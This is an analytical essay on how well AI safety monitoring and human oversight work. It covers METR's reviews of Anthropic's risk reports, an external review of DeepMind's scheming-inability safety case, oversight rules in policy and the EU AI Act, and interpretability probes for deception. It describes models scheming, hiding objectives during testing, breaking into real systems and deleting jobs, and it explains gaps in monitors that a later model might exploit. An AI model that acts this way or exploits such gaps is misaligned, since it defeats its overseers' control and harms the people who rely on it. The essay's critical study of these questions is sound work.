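In October, METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training preventing one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

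Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who relied on the public version would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much, even though Anthropic had listed many of the monitoring's limitations.

The reason for a low risk rating matters because some reasons stop applying as models become more capable. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe even if its monitor is poor, but its successor may be able to cause one. A low rating for the successor would have to depend much more on monitoring and training. A company that read METR's agreement with the earlier rating as approval of its monitoring could then keep relying on a weak monitor after its models become capable of causing a catastrophe.

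METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of that model automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report did not establish this. That review concerned a staff survey, not a monitor, and METR based its agreement on other evidence that had since appeared. None of these reviews found that Anthropic should have rated a risk as high.

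Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not examine the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes that did not alter any conclusion.

Anthropic has publicly responded to such concerns mainly by offering outside evaluators more access. Five days before the review appeared, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so outside evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

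METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November, after the new access began. METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know more than they would from the company's word alone, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't check.

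### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety argument can depend on human oversight as much as on an automated monitor. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

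Requiring such a high level of stealth depends on the premise that "[h]umans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to cause severe harm. If oversight is weaker than that, a much less capable model could do serious damage, and passing the stealth tests would be weaker evidence of safety.

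*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges this premise. Six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, looked for the evidence behind it, which DeepMind had described as "threat modelling and examples". They found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had worked in the past. They considered this an intuitive analogy, with no case studies or data to support it.

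The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one change got through ordinary checks and caused the damage without anyone having to hide anything.

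These examples weaken the premise but don't refute the whole safety case. Both were accidents, and oversight might work better or worse against deliberate sabotage. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, although the CrowdStrike losses were well above it. Elsewhere, DeepMind counts only large-scale harm to humanity as severe, and by that standard perhaps neither case qualifies. The dispute is therefore partly about which harms the safety case was meant to rule out, which DeepMind had not defined in it.

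A further objection is that the argument may not stay valid for long. The safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, but developers are actively building some of them because they want models to understand their situation and work independently. The reviewers also warn that staff who depend too much on AI could gradually weaken a company's safeguards, leaving gaps that a later model might exploit. They describe this organisation-wide automation complacency as a possible route to harm, not as something that has happened at DeepMind.

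The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had intended it only as research. If it was only research, its unsupported premise cannot have led to a bad deployment.

### Rules that require human oversight

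Governments also rely on human oversight when they make it a condition for using AI. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it correctly. The policies can then make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and that official may get the blame when the algorithm fails.

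As with the Volkswagen emissions test, whether requiring a reviewer does harm depends on what would have happened without the requirement. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the requirement may help a little or do nothing. If the agency would have had to abandon the algorithm, the requirement does harm by allowing its use. Green therefore proposes requiring agencies to show first that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works.

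Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing them must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act became law in August 2024, and these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

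Teaching people about their typical errors is a modest safeguard. In Skitka's flight experiment, it helped when the automated aid gave wrong instructions but not when the aid missed events. A company could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a similar training course and still have reviewers who overlook what the system fails to flag.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can correctly interpret a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation has to be. A saliency map would satisfy a permissive reading of this requirement, even though such maps can look convincing when a model has learned nothing.

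They call a safety claim fragile if independent people can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. Their main example is a claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model without one, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two. They think ordinary testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as a claim that measurable bias is below some limit.

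### The case for publishing and using imperfect monitors

Much of the criticism of these companies was possible only because they published their arguments. The DeepMind reviewers say this too, and they want other developers to publish theirs. Mowshowitz disputes many of Anthropic's arguments but welcomes the August report because the company disclosed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. These disclosures and criticisms do not show that Anthropic's monitoring is worse than that of companies that publish less.

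Outside review can also reveal gaps before the reviewers reach a conclusion. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered, while gathering material for METR, that it had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which led Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts.

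Monitoring in daily use has found problems that testing before release missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Without that monitoring, Anthropic might have learned of the behaviour much later, or only through damage, as it did with the agents that deleted the jobs.

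Seth and Sankarapu consider interpretability tools, which read a model's internals, necessary but not yet sufficient for claims about hidden objectives. They want outside evaluators to be able to use probes as well as ordinary tests. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a contest in which teams with interpretability tools were more successful at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. The contest is weaker evidence for the tools because the difference in data access could explain the result.

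Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more pessimistic about these tools. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach is likely to detect deception with high reliability, but interpretability is still worth having as one layer among several. Using several layers is sound as long as they don't all miss the same cases and nobody treats a lack of warnings from one layer as proof of safety.

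### The comparison nobody observes

None of these reports or reviews has a no-monitor baseline. Reviewers can examine a monitor's coverage and test results and judge whether a company's conclusion follows from them, but they can't observe what the company would have done with the same model without the monitor. Even a poor monitor probably helped if the company would have deployed the model anyway. But it could have made things worse if the company would otherwise have kept the model away from sensitive systems or delayed its use.

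Anthropic responded to the break-ins by pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them. It resumed most of the training once the classifier was running. The alternative to monitored training during those weeks was therefore no training. If the classifier misses much of what it is meant to catch, the resumed training is riskier than the pause was, as in Whitmeyer's example of a team that trusts a weak monitor.

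But a pause of a few weeks doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if no adequate classifier had been possible. It might have kept every environment paused until people could review it by hand, as it planned to do for some of the riskiest, or it might have given in to commercial pressure and resumed training without a monitor. A company could make it easier to compare a monitor with having none by recording, before it tests the monitor, what it will do if the monitor fails the test.
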